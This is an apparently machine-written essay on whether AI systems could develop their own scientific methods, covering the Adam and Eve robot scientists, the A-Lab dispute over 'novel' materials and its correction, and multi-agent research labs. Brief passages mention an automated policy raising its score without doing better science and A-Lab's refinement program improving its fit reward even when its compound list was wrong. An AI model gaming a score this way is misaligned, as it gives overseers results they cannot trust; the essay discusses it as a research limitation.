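# Scientific methods developed by AI systems, and what their knowledge would look like to people

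## What a scientific method of AI systems' own would be

AI has been used in scientific work since the 1960s. DENDRAL, a program from 1965, inferred the structure of molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. It generated candidate structures, compared each with the spectrum and discarded those that didn't fit. Its rules were explicit, and a chemist could inspect every step. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) contrasts DENDRAL with today's research agents, AI systems that plan and carry out research steps on their own with tools such as code, literature search or laboratory equipment. Most of these agents run on large language models, and how they reach a conclusion is largely hidden. Some, called AI scientists, combine hypothesis, experiment, interpretation and revision in one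 process.

As AI systems multiply and exchange results, they might come to follow scientific rules that no person wrote. Whether that could happen, and whether people could check and understand the results, depends first on what a scientific method is.

### Methods and standards

A scientific method is the shared rules by which a community chooses questions, tests answers, records results and lets others check them. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, illustrates such rules with the polymerase chain reaction, the usual technique for copying DNA. Each step has to meet the benchmarks that biologists currently accept, and someone has to be able to explain, in biologists' terms, how the outcome came about. Ratti calls these two conditions tracking and tracing. A procedure that satisfies both can still give a wrong answer, but the error is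 easier to spot.

A method is standardised when many systems follow it in the same form, so that one can check and reuse another's results. Even simple instructions are hard to standardise. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, Ross King (2026) gives the example of "mix", which one laboratory robot carries out by shaking, another by stirring, and a third by sucking the liquid up and down. In some experiments the difference matters, so two laboratories can follow the same written protocol and run different experiments. To reduce such differences, researchers have built machine-readable languages such as XDL, which describes a chemical synthesis independently of the hardware. King wants the record to include what physically happened as well as the command, since a robot told to dispense 100 microlitres may dispense a different amount.

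### Who makes the rules

Three situations are easy to confuse. AI systems may automate the human method, follow rules that people designed for them, or devise and adopt rules themselves.

If a laboratory's rule is to repeat a measurement three times before reporting it, a robot that makes the three measurements has automated a human practice. Engineers could also build a common database for a thousand agents and program it to reject any finding until two other agents have rerun the analysis. No human laboratory works like that, but people still wrote the rule. The agents would have a rule of their own only if some of them worked out from past results that a different check caught more errors and began to use it, and other agents then adopted it. A check that one agent used only once would not count as a method. Classifying a real system requires finding out who wrote its rules, who could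 change them and whether other systems adopted the changes.

Most current work is automation. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey, describes agents as mostly confined to existing workflows and treats inventing instruments and conceptual frameworks as a future step. Even the automation may lack the self-correction that research depends on. Ríos-García and colleagues ran three language models more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains and classified the steps in the agents' reasoning. In 68% of the runs, the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. It never updated a belief in 71% of the runs, and it revised one in response to contrary evidence in only 26%. The study is limited because one of the tested models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also did the classifying, and because all three models (the others were GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120b) were more than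 a year old by December 2026.

*OmniScientist* (2025) describes a system with rules that people designed for AI agents. Its developers built the infrastructure and norms of human research into the workflow the agents use to collaborate. But writing a norm into the software does not ensure that an agent reasons by it. In experiments by Ríos-García and colleagues, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success. The scaffold, which is the software that formats the model's prompts and routes its tool calls, accounted for 1.5%. They compared only two general-purpose scaffolds, so a system built around scientific norms might do better.

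*Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (Krenn and Champion, 2026) makes the most definite proposal for how AI systems could devise their own rules for doing science. It suggests expressing the rules as policies, which are explicit ways of generating hypotheses, designing experiments or overthrowing theories. Each policy would run in simulated worlds and be scored on what it discovered there, and a search would keep the best policies or a varied set of good ones. Krenn and Champion acknowledge that a policy could learn to raise its score without doing better science, an instance of Goodhart's law. They report no trial of the idea. People would presumably still choose the score, and so decide what makes a rule good, even if machines wrote the rules. Early real cases may well divide the work in the same way.

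### Hybrid and automated science

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) distinguished a hybrid scenario, in which machines carry out part of science and people deal with the results, from an automated scenario, in which machines carry out all of it. *More-than-human science*, an essay on his ideas, takes the automated scenario to include theorising and building models. Humphreys thought that science was in the hybrid scenario and would stay there in the near term, but that computers had already become superior authorities on some questions. People therefore faced what he called the "anthropocentric predicament" of how to understand and evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities.

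In hybrid science, the models and notations have to suit both the computer and the human reader. In a fully automated science, nobody has to read the results, so that reason for keeping them legible disappears. Ratti thinks Humphreys is too pessimistic about the hybrid case, because scientists keep control over important parts of a machine-learning system even when they cannot interpret what it has learned.

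Humphreys distinguishes hybrid from fully automated science by who does the work, not by who makes the rules. A fully automated science could follow rules written by people indefinitely, and a hybrid one could include a rule devised by machines.

King divides the same range more finely, into six levels of autonomy. The defining feature of Level 3 is the closed loop, in which the results of one experiment determine the next without human intervention.

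| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Calculates or searches on request | Question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: task | One bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task and interpret the result |
| 2: workflow | Several linked tasks; may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly |
| 3: closed loop | Selects and runs experiments and updates a model, within a fixed question | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
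| 4: research programme | Forms subsidiary questions and hypotheses and tests them, within a broad domain | Set goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: open-ended | Identifies important problems and creates new concepts and experimental methods | No part in the discovery process |

Up to level 4, a system works within a domain that people have defined. At level 5, it finds problems itself and develops the concepts and experimental methods it needs. King places no existing system at level 5. People still largely determine the instruments, the permitted actions and the language in which a system can state a hypothesis. Adam, the first robot scientist, could choose among growth experiments on yeast but could not invent another kind of experiment. The levels measure human intervention, so a level 3 system may make a more important discovery than a level 5 system. They also describe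 one system at a time. A lone level 5 system would have its own way of working, but a scientific method needs a community that shares it.

### The argument that it could happen

The case for expecting such a community rests on three developments. Automated experiments let a system find out quickly whether a way of working succeeds. Formalisation, which means writing claims, methods or proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check, lets one system verify another's results without a person reading them. Shared memory, a common store of findings, code and failures, lets each agent use what the others have learned. With all three, ways of working whose results survive checking should spread, even if nobody designed them. *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, 2023) argues that a closed-loop system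 could detach itself from human-led science and its biases, even if it first inherited those biases from people, and explore regions that human scientists may never reach.

The part about experimentation assumes that enough experiments can be run. Software agents are easy to copy, but instruments, samples and reagents are not, and King warns that a million agents producing hypotheses could create a bottleneck in verification. The shortage is probably worse for methods than for single results. One good experiment can count heavily against a hypothesis, but to learn whether five repeats work better than three, a system needs a long series of findings and some later knowledge of which were true. Simulated worlds could easily supply that series, but it would be useful only if rules that succeed in a simulation also succeed in a laboratory. Zenil and colleagues concede that automation without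 human input easily leads to overfitting, where a model fits the data it has seen and fails on anything new.

Formalisation assumes that the formal record matches the world. In mathematics there is little gap between the two, since a proof is all the evidence a theorem needs, and software called a proof assistant can check every step of it. In the empirical sciences, a computer can confirm that a conclusion follows from the recorded data and still miss that the data are bad. King's example is a correctly calculated statistical test on measurements from a broken instrument. His remedy is physical evidence for every step. For instance, a balance reading that confirms the transfer of a liquid is better evidence than a log entry showing that the robot received the command.

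Shared memory helps only if its entries are independent of one another and the agents use them, and either condition could fail. King notes that ten papers on the same dataset are not ten confirmations, and that one software defect can lead several laboratories to reproduce the same false result. He therefore distinguishes a repeatable result, which recurs under the same conditions, from a reproducible one, which still holds when the laboratory, operator or instrument changes. Agents that share code and a memory could easily collect repeatable results and mistake them for reproducible ones. For the same reason, he does not accept review by another language model as a sufficient check. Errors also become harder to trace. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) argues that with autonomous agents it is no longer clear what happened in a study, who is responsible for it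 or whether anyone can verify the results.

Ríos-García and colleagues have some evidence on whether agents would use a common store. They placed parts of other agents' earlier runs in an agent's history before it began a new attempt. On routine computational work, one or two successful steps were enough to improve the outcome. The tasks most like research required agents to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify a molecule from its spectra. On these tasks, the agents improved only when they received a nearly complete successful run.

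Even if all three premises hold, AI systems might still end up using the human method, only faster. Language models learn from what people have written, and King observes that training a system to predict the existing literature rewards conformity with it. The argument shows how new rules could spread among AI systems, but it gives less reason to think that those rules would differ from the ones people already use.

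### Results that are beyond people

A correct result can be out of people's reach in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

A proof by an AI system may be too long for a person to read. Suppose a program proves a statement by working through ten million cases, each simple enough for a schoolchild to check. A person who checked one case a minute for eight hours a day would need 57 years. The obvious remedy is to have a second, independent program check the proof.

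A discovery made by an AI system's own scientific method may come without an explanation. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine that a computer finds the best material yet for storing energy in batteries. Its formula fits on one line, and any competent laboratory can test the material. But if chemists cannot tell why it works, they can use it but cannot apply the principle to other problems.

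Or it may use unfamiliar concepts. Humphreys quotes a remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg about a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a mountain of data, with nothing labelled temperature or turbulence. A reader who knew only the positions of molecules would not understand the sentence "the temperature rose", although it is short and true. People may be in the same position with machine-learning systems. Ratti describes how psychiatrists choose features of a brain scan that mean something in their field, such as the thickness of the cortex, whereas a neural network constructs its own features, which may not correspond to any psychiatric concept.

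Alien science refers to results that may work but that people find hard or impossible to understand or check. The three obstacles can occur together, but it is useful to distinguish them, because a program that checks a very long proof does not explain it.

### What it means to understand a theory

This literature usually starts from a criterion that the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003). Under this criterion, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given setting if they can see qualitatively what typically follows from it "without performing exact calculations". A phenomenon can be understood if there is an intelligible theory of it. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed can will raise the pressure, because faster molecules strike the walls harder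 and more often. A person who can only get the right pressure by feeding numbers into a program does not understand gases by this criterion.

The criterion can apply to machines because it concerns what a scientist can do with a theory, not what understanding feels like. It also doesn't treat intelligibility as a fixed property of the theory. *Technological Understanding* (2025), which discusses de Regt's work, stresses that standards of intelligibility may vary between scientific communities. A theory could therefore be intelligible to a community of AI systems but not to any human. *The Denario project* (2025) asks, in the terms of the philosopher Imre Lakatos, whether a research programme can make progress without a theoretical core that people can understand.

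The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's 2017 book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, objects that a just-so story, an explanation made up to fit the facts, seems able to meet his conditions for understanding. So a fluent explanation from a language model or a person is weak evidence of understanding until somebody has used it on a new case.

The criterion is also hard to apply to a computer, as Krenn and Champion acknowledge, because algorithms only calculate and it is not obvious what "without performing exact calculations" means for them. They propose testing understanding through teaching, so that a system shows it understands a theory if it can teach the theory to others. King reports a similar 2018 experiment by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues, in which people could not reliably work out a certain concept from examples alone but could apply it to new cases once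 they had the definition that a program had learned. Krenn and Champion concede that a teaching test cannot run at a large scale. With human pupils, the test would also fail a system that understood something no person could learn.

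## Adam and Eve, the first robot scientists

Adam and Eve were laboratory robots that ran closed loops of experiments well before language models could plan research. Ross King's group built Adam at Aberystwyth University in Wales to work out what the genes of baker's yeast do, and later built Eve to look for drugs. Both machines are now part of the field's history, and they followed rules written by people. But King still argues that scientific knowledge should take the same form as Adam's.

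### How a robot works out what a gene does

Yeast makes the substances it needs through chains of chemical reactions. Each reaction depends on an enzyme, and genes carry the instructions for making enzymes. If a biologist deletes a gene and the yeast stops growing on a basic medium, the missing enzyme probably made something the cell needs. Adding substances to the medium then shows which step is missing. *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, a university lecture (Craven, 2009), gives the example of yeast without the gene YPR060C, which does not grow on the basic medium. Adding a substance called chorismate doesn't restore growth, but adding prephenate does. Normal cells turn chorismate into prephenate, so the gene probably encodes the enzyme for that step.

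*The Robot Scientist Project* (King, Young and colleagues, 2005) describes the prototype in which King's group first automated this reasoning. The program contained a model of one small part of yeast metabolism, the pathway that makes three amino acids. The group wrote the model in Prolog, a language whose programs consist of logical statements. The model was a network of substances connected by arrows that represented reactions. If a route led from the medium to all three amino acids, the program predicted that the strain would grow.

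The program generated hypotheses by abduction, which means reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it. For example, a cell that grows can make the amino acid tryptophan. This cell does not grow, so perhaps it cannot make tryptophan. The inference is not logically valid, since the cell may have failed to grow for some other reason, so an experiment has to test it. Every hypothesis had the same form: a particular gene encodes the enzyme for a particular reaction.

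The robot then mixed a yeast strain with a medium, and a plate reader measured whether the yeast had grown. The program eliminated the hypotheses that the result contradicted and revised the probabilities of the others. According to Craven, a hypothesis's probability depended on how compactly it explained the observations so far. The program then picked the next experiment. People still carried the trays to and from the incubator, but they did not design the experiments or interpret the results.

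### Choosing an experiment by price and information

The prototype had to rediscover the functions of eight genes that biologists already understood. According to Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot could add nine substances, singly or in pairs, which made 360 possible experiments. Running all of them would have taken about six months, and the most expensive substance cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest.

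Ideally, the program would compare every possible sequence of experiments and choose the one with the lowest expected total price. That calculation quickly becomes impractical, so the group used an approximation, which Craven describes. For each available experiment, the program added its price to an estimate of the cost of finishing afterwards. The estimate was the average price of the other experiments multiplied by the number of experiments still needed.

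That number comes from information theory. Singling out a hypothesis with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) yes-or-no answers, so a hypothesis with a probability of 1/4 takes two. The program rounded each figure up to a whole number of tests and took an average weighted by probability. The number of tests needed to finish with a set of hypotheses is then J = Σ p × ⌈log₂(1/p)⌉, where the probabilities within the set add up to one. The program calculated J for the hypotheses that would remain after a positive result and for those that would remain after a negative one, and weighted the two by how likely each result was.

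Suppose that four hypotheses are equally likely. One test would be positive under two of them and negative under the other two. Either result leaves two hypotheses, and halving the possibilities in this way yields 1 bit of information. Another test would be positive under only one hypothesis. It has a one-in-four chance of identifying the correct hypothesis, which yields 2 bits, and a three-in-four chance of eliminating only one, which yields about 0.42 bits. Its average yield is about 0.81 bits. The first test is better if both cost the same, but the second can be better if it is sufficiently cheaper. The prices in this table are invented, and the other tests cost 100 on average.

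| Test | Information | Price | Further tests expected | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split (two and two) | 1 bit | 60 | 1 | 160 |
| Uneven split (one and three), cheap | 0.81 bits | 5 | 1.5 | 155 |
| Uneven split (one and three), dearer | 0.81 bits | 20 | 1.5 | 170 |

The less informative test has the lower expected total cost if its price is 5. At a price of 20 it has the higher one, but only because the rule rounds up the number of tests still needed. It assumes that three remaining hypotheses take two more tests, whereas testing them one at a time takes 1.67 on average. Using 1.67, the expected total is 145, and the less informative test is still cheaper overall.

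*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reports that, in the laboratory, the rule cut costs threefold compared with always choosing the cheapest experiment and a hundredfold compared with choosing at random. The group also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists, and the best of them needed about as many rounds as the robot. The saving over always choosing the cheapest experiment may depend on the setting. In an earlier simulation by Bryant, Muggleton and colleagues, described in *Combining inductive logic programming, active learning and robotics* (2001), that strategy cost less overall than the rule but took ten days to reach 80% accuracy, while the rule took four.

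For five of the eight genes, even a perfect choice of experiments could only narrow the answer to between two and four candidate enzymes, because the robot lacked the substances needed to tell them apart.

The researchers compared the three strategies, while the robot applied the one it was given and could not have replaced it with a better one.

### What Adam found, and how people checked it

Adam was the larger, fully automated successor. It could start more than a thousand experiments a day, and people only had to load supplies and remove waste, although its builders advised keeping a technician nearby. In *The Automation of Science*, King, Rowland and colleagues (2009) describe using Adam to look for new knowledge. Its model covered about 1,200 genes and 800 substances. The gaps in the model were orphan enzymes. Biologists believe the reactions these enzymes catalyze take place in yeast,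 but they do not know which genes encode the enzymes.

Purely logical abduction was too slow for a model of this size. According to the paper's *Supporting Online Material*, Adam instead listed the orphan reactions and worked out which of them the cell needed for growth. It then looked up genes that encode the same kind of enzyme in other organisms, searched the yeast genome for similar sequences, and treated any close match as a hypothesis.

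One of the orphans was an enzyme that fungi use to make the amino acid lysine. Biologists had studied it since the 1950s without settling which genes encode it. Adam's database contained one gene for the enzyme, from the rat, and Adam found three similar genes in yeast. For each of the three, Adam grew a strain without the gene alongside normal yeast, with and without an added substance from the same part of the lysine pathway. It grew 24 copies of each combination and arranged them on the plate so that differences between positions would even out.

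Biologists had already found most of the yeast mutants that fail to grow, so Adam had to look for small differences in growth. It used decision trees, a statistical method, to test whether the added substance affected the mutant differently from normal yeast, and estimated how often random labels would have given an equally good result. It did not use the cost rule for this work, though it did separately repeat the prototype's rediscovery task, with slightly better results.

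Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 orphan enzymes. Twelve that had no previous evidence passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Six others already had strong support in the literature that was missing from Adam's database, so they served as an unplanned check on the method. Of the remaining two, one fell short of significance and one was probably wrong.

The confirmation is fairly weak for most of the twelve, because growth is indirect evidence of what an enzyme does. The researchers tested the three lysine genes directly by purifying the protein each one encodes and measuring its activity in a test tube. All three proteins had the predicted activity. One of these genes was among the six with existing support, so only two of the twelve new findings had a direct biochemical test.

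Adam concluded, probably wrongly, that a gene called BCY1 encodes the enzyme glutaminase. The statistical evidence was among the strongest in the study, and all 11 substances tested had the predicted effect. But BCY1 was already known to help control other enzymes, which could explain the growth pattern by itself. Adam's model contained reactions but no control mechanisms, so it could not represent this explanation, and repeating the experiments would only have made its conclusion look more certain.

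*The Automation of Science* describes the new knowledge as "of a modest kind" and considers the objection that it was already implicit in how people had set up the problem. Still, decades of research had missed it. The supplement suggests this was because 14 of the 20 genes have near-duplicates in the genome, so deleting one of them changes growth only slightly, and detecting the change takes many careful measurements. Such work suits a robot, but King admitted at the time, in remarks repeated in Discover's *I, for One, Welcome Our New Robot Scientist Overlords*, that spending Adam's budget on human biologists would probably have been more cost-effective.

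### Eve's search for drugs

Eve worked on early-stage drug discovery and followed a different loop from Adam's. In an essay for the OECD, King, Peter and Courtney describe its three modes. In the first, Eve tests compounds from a chemical library one after another, as conventional screening does. In the second, it retests the promising ones several times to remove false positives. In the third, it fits a function that predicts a compound's activity from its structure, uses the function to choose new compounds, tests them and fits the function again.

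This is a form of active learning, in which a system chooses the examples it learns from. Conventional screening tests the whole library without using early results to choose later tests. King points out that a system looking for the best compound should mostly test those it predicts will do well, while one building an accurate model should test where the model is most uncertain, even if nothing there is likely to become a drug. He cites a later system that studied combinations of 206 drugs in 16 cell lines and made useful predictions after about 4% of the possible experiments.

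The essay's evidence that Eve saved money is economic modelling in which selecting compounds this way beat standard screening in most circumstances. According to the essay, Eve's most significant discovery was that triclosan, an antimicrobial used in toothpaste, blocks a mechanism that malaria parasites need.

Adam's hypotheses were statements about genes, which could be true or false, while Eve's were functions fitted to data. Such a function can identify a good compound without showing why it works. Later automated laboratories, such as A-Lab, mostly follow Eve's approach.

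### The case for formal languages

Adam's builders wanted to record its reasoning as well as its results, so they adapted EXPO, an ontology of scientific experiments. An ontology is an explicit list of the kinds of things in a field and the relations that can hold between them. EXPO separates, for example, a study from its trials and a trial from its replicates. Organized this way, the record of Adam's work contains more than 10,000 units of research, nested ten levels deep and connected to 6.6 million growth measurements.

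The researchers hoped that a record like this would be easy to reuse, and tried it on a question that Adam had not set out to answer. In Adam's data, most strains with a deleted gene had a slightly higher maximum growth rate than normal yeast, although biologists commonly assumed that normal yeast had evolved to grow as fast as possible. This was a real second use of the data, but by the same people who had designed the record.

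In his 2026 survey, King argues more generally that science should prefer formal languages (logic, probability, mathematics and computer programs) because only they are clear enough for people and machines to exchange, combine and reproduce results freely. One of his examples is a yeast protocol with the instruction to incubate a culture "with shaking overnight at 30 °C". The shaker might turn 20 times a minute or 400, and "overnight" might mean 12 hours or 24. A formal protocol has to state the speed and duration. Once claims are in a formal language, a program can also find contradictions between them and derive their consequences.

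The 2009 paper made much the same argument, but King thinks translating knowledge into formal claims has since become cheaper. The expert systems of the 1980s depended on people who interviewed specialists and wrote out their knowledge as rules, which was slow and expensive. King proposes that language models translate the scientific literature into formal claims. Other programs would then check the claims for consistency and link each one to its evidence, and people or experiments would settle whatever remained in doubt. He concludes that certified scientific knowledge can now be generated at scale.

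That conclusion is stronger than his own caveats justify. He acknowledges that language models still make mistakes with complex tables, figures and conditions that a paper leaves implicit. Checking for consistency would catch only some of these mistakes. If a model drops the "may" from "protein A may activate protein B", the resulting claim is well formed and need not contradict anything in the database, so a person or another program still has to compare it with the paper.

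King also concedes that a formal language limits what scientists can discover, because they can only state hypotheses that the language can express. BCY1 is a small example. He says natural language is still necessary because it can describe a new observation before anyone has a formal term for it. He therefore wants two linked records of every study, one for people and one for machines.

### A memory that keeps its disagreements

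The machine-readable records would go into what King calls a scientific memory. It would hold competing hypotheses, each with a probability, and link every change in a probability to the experiment that caused it. An ordinary database might record that a gene encodes a certain enzyme and replace the entry when somebody corrects it. If two laboratories disagreed about the gene, the scientific memory would keep both results, along with the strains and instruments each had used. It would also keep earlier versions, so that a later user could reconstruct which probabilities the system had assigned and why.

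The memory would keep negative results permanently, but King would count a failure to find an effect as evidence only if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect one. Inconclusive results should stay marked as such, with a note of what further measurement would settle them.

The prototype's loop stopped when one hypothesis was left, so it could have ended with a false one if all the original hypotheses had been false. King sees the same danger in any system that compares only the hypotheses it already has, because their probabilities will add up to one even if they all predict the data badly. He therefore wants the memory to check how well the best hypothesis predicts the data in absolute terms, and to keep a list of observations that no current model explains.

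This is a design, and the systems King cites cover only parts of it. They include Genesis-DB, a database for automated laboratories, and RIMBO, an ontology for recording why a model was revised. If many AI systems used such a memory in the same form, it would standardise a large part of their scientific method, but people would have designed the standard.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

An obvious objection is that much of what makes an experiment work is never written down. King himself provides much of the evidence for this. The builders of expert systems interviewed specialists who often could not put into words how they reached their judgements. Published methods contain phrases such as "washed thoroughly" or "using the standard procedure" and rely on the reader's training for the rest. A language model can translate such a sentence into logic, but the translation will still lack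 the missing detail.

Journals reward novelty, so negative results also tend to go unpublished. King, Peter and Courtney report that automated projects in chemistry, materials and metallurgy have all lacked data on failed experiments, which scientists have no incentive to record. This gap would distort the probabilities in a scientific memory. Suppose ten laboratories try a synthesis, one succeeds, and only that one publishes. A memory built from the literature would contain one success and no failures, so its estimate of the method's reliability would be far too high.

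One argument for automated laboratories is that they create a better record as they work. A robot can't fill in missing details from training, as a technician could, so somebody has to specify settings such as the shaker's speed before it can run. The system can then record the settings, times and readings with little extra work, whether or not the experiment succeeds. Adam's published results, for example, include the two hypotheses for which it found no significant evidence alongside the other eighteen.

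However, some of the unwritten skill is still needed elsewhere. Adam needed a technician nearby, and King notes that faults a person would instinctively correct can stop an automated workflow. He also thinks that remote automated laboratories are poorly suited to experiments that require improvisation or an expert's manual skill. The fuller record therefore covers the experiments that robots can do, which are not representative of science as a whole.

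Another response is to retest published claims. King describes a project in which Eve helped to test statements from papers on breast cancer, using two teams and two cell lines. The project found significant evidence that 43 statements were repeatable, and evidence that 22 were reproducible or robust when conditions changed. King suspects that when a laboratory can repeat its own result and others cannot, the published protocol has usually left something out. The drop from 43 to 22 fits that explanation, but some of the findings may hold in only one kind of cell.

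These replies seem largely right for future experiments in automated laboratories, but they help much less with the existing literature. If chemists published the one synthesis that worked and never recorded the nine that failed, a robot could retest the success but would have to rediscover the failures by experiment.

### What Adam's knowledge looked like

Adam's conclusions were short and used biologists' own terms. A biologist can understand a statement like "The gene YER152C encodes this enzyme", question it and test it at the bench, as the researchers in Aberystwyth did.

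The formal record behind those conclusions takes up 366 megabytes. A person reading at an ordinary speed for eight hours a day would need well over a year to finish it. Its makers intended it for computers to analyse, and described their paper as "simply the human-friendly summary of the formalization". A person can still follow any single branch. The supplement prints one, which starts with the whole investigation and narrows to the study of the lysine enzyme, the gene YER152C, a trial with added lysine, and a single replicate, which contains 349 measurements of yeast growing in one well.

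## A-Lab and the dispute over its new materials

A-Lab is an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. It makes inorganic powders of the kind used in batteries and ceramics. In November 2023 its builders reported that in 17 days it had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets. Other chemists soon disputed this, questioning how the laboratory identified its products and what its builders meant by "novel". The builders published a correction in 2026.

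### How A-Lab made and identified a compound

The targets came from calculations by Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database. For each candidate, a program estimates the crystal's energy from quantum mechanics and compares it with the energy of the same atoms arranged as other compounds. If no alternative has a lower energy, the candidate should be stable, but the calculation does not show how to make it.

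*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how A-Lab found recipes for inorganic compounds. Chemists usually make such compounds by mixing powders and heating them until they react. A-Lab's software worked much as a chemist with a good library would, using a database of 33,343 of these procedures from 24,304 publications. Its first recipe for a magnesium nickel phosphate used the most common source of each element. For the second, it found a similar compound in the database, a barium magnesium phosphate, and replaced the barium ingredient with a nickel one. A separate model predicted the furnace temperature.

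Robot arms handled the powders, carried the crucibles to the furnaces and prepared the products for X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, so each compound has a characteristic pattern of peaks. One program matched the measured peaks to compounds it had been trained to recognise. A second program used Rietveld refinement to estimate how much of each compound was present. It calculated the pattern that the proposed mixture should give, then adjusted quantities such as the size of the crystal's repeating unit until the calculated pattern matched the measured one. If the target made up more than half of the product, A-Lab counted the synthesis as a success and stopped.

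When a recipe failed, A-Lab's program used the result to choose another. Its first four recipes for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, gave glassy products at 1,100 °C. At 800 °C all four produced the same two simpler phosphates. Turning that pair into the target would release only 8 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom, which is too little to drive the reaction well. The program therefore looked for ingredients that might avoid the pair. One combination formed a different intermediate compound, and turning that into the target would release 77 meV per atom. At 1,000 °C this combination gave a product that was 75% CaFe₂P₂O₉.

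A-Lab also reused its findings about individual reactions. In the search for another phosphate, its earlier finding that calcium hydroxide turns into calcium oxide below 700 °C cut the number of possible experiments from 72 to 48.

This is the kind of closed loop that King classifies as level 3. People chose the targets and wrote the rules, including the 50% threshold.

### What the critics found

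*Challenges in high-throughput inorganic materials prediction and autonomous synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the diffraction data for all the reported successes and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. It argued that automated Rietveld refinement was not yet reliable and that many of the fits were too poor to support the claimed compounds.

The supplement to the 2023 article suggests why. A compound that has never been made has no measured diffraction pattern, so the builders had to train the identification program on patterns calculated from predicted structures. These calculations make crystals about 4% too large on average, which shifts the peaks. The builders corrected the sizes with a set of neural networks, which reduced the average error on test structures from 4.02% to 1.78%. They trained the refinement program on eight patterns, all from samples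 of one compound, and tested it on three mixtures of two others. That is little data for a program that had to judge dozens of unfamiliar materials. The program also earned its reward by bringing the calculated pattern closer to the measured one, which it could do even when the list of compounds was wrong.

The critics' other main objection concerned atomic disorder. Each element has its own positions in the predicted crystals, but similar elements often share positions in real ones. Suppose a compound contains equal amounts of iron and chromium. The two might alternate like the colours on a chessboard in an ordered crystal, while each of those positions in a disordered crystal is equally likely to hold either element. The formula is the same, but the disordered crystal is more symmetrical on average and lacks some of the diffraction peaks the ordered one would show.

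Heat favours disorder, because atoms have far more random arrangements than orderly ones. Modelling disorder takes a lot of computation, and the predictions left it out. According to the critics, the disordered version of a predicted compound is very often an alloy or solid solution that chemists already know. A-Lab could therefore aim for a new ordered crystal, make a familiar disordered one and report a success. Diffraction doesn't always reveal the mistake. Iron and chromium, for example, scatter X-rays almost equally, so the peaks that would distinguish the two versions are faint.

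### The correction

The builders answered both objections in *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026). They dropped one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed A-Lab's conclusion for 36 of 40 compounds. The other four were inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone. That leaves 36 successes among 57 targets, or 63%, down from the original 71%.

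They wrote that readers had misinterpreted the claim of novelty, and that "novel" had meant new to the platform that made the predictions, "not necessarily new to science". The article's title was also changed, from the accelerated synthesis of "novel materials" to that of "inorganic materials", which is why later papers cite it under two titles. The correction notice mentions the changes to the text but not the change to the title.

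This concedes most of the critics' case on novelty, since a compound that is new to the software may have been known to chemists for decades, but it does not concede that the identifications were generally wrong. The manual analysis went through peer review and deserves more weight than the automated one. But it used the same diffraction patterns, so it could not add evidence where those patterns barely distinguish order from disorder. A technique such as neutron diffraction could help there, because neutrons distinguish iron from chromium much better than X-rays do.

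A-Lab had needed 17 days to produce its results, and the correction took more than two years.

### Why speed did not help

Faster experiments reduce random errors, because a laboratory can repeat a measurement and take the average, but they don't correct a flawed standard of evidence. If a program mistakes disordered crystals for ordered ones, it will keep doing so however many samples it analyzes, and the laboratory will only collect false successes more quickly. Adam's probable mistake about the gene BCY1 was of the same kind.

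A-Lab's program used the same identifications to decide when to end a search and to learn about reactions. A misidentified powder could therefore end one search too early and distort the choice of recipes in another.

*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites A-Lab as a case in which people had to correct or dispute claims after the automated loop had finished. It proposes that an automated laboratory should link every claim to its evidence and to the rule used to accept it. A claim that a material is new would then point to the sample, the diffraction file, the database used for comparison and the definition of "new". A critic could see whether a mistake lay in the measurement, its interpretation, the comparison or the definition.

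Such a record might have prevented the confusion over "new to the platform", because someone would have had to write down the definition. But as Yin and colleagues acknowledge, a record can accurately preserve a bad criterion. Someone still has to question the criterion, preferably before the laboratory applies it to every sample.

### Agents that did not accept their own success

AI agents at the Institute of Science Tokyo did question their own evidence. The result of one experiment agreed with their theory, but they classified it as inconclusive. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) describes the laboratory, whose agents ran on language models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

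The agents worked with defects in diamond, in which a nitrogen atom sits next to a gap in the crystal. Each defect has a quantum property called spin. Microwave pulses rotate the spin, and the defect's brightness under a laser shows the result. Each spin responds slightly differently to the same pulse, and the detector records only the average over many spins.

Several agents proposed research questions, and another, acting as principal investigator, chose among them and developed the theory. Others checked the mathematics, operated the instrument or coordinated the work. Over about 30 hours, the principal investigator rejected 75 proposals. The proposers kept returning to the same few ideas until the manager agent put them on a list of exclusions. The next nine proposals explored seven new directions.

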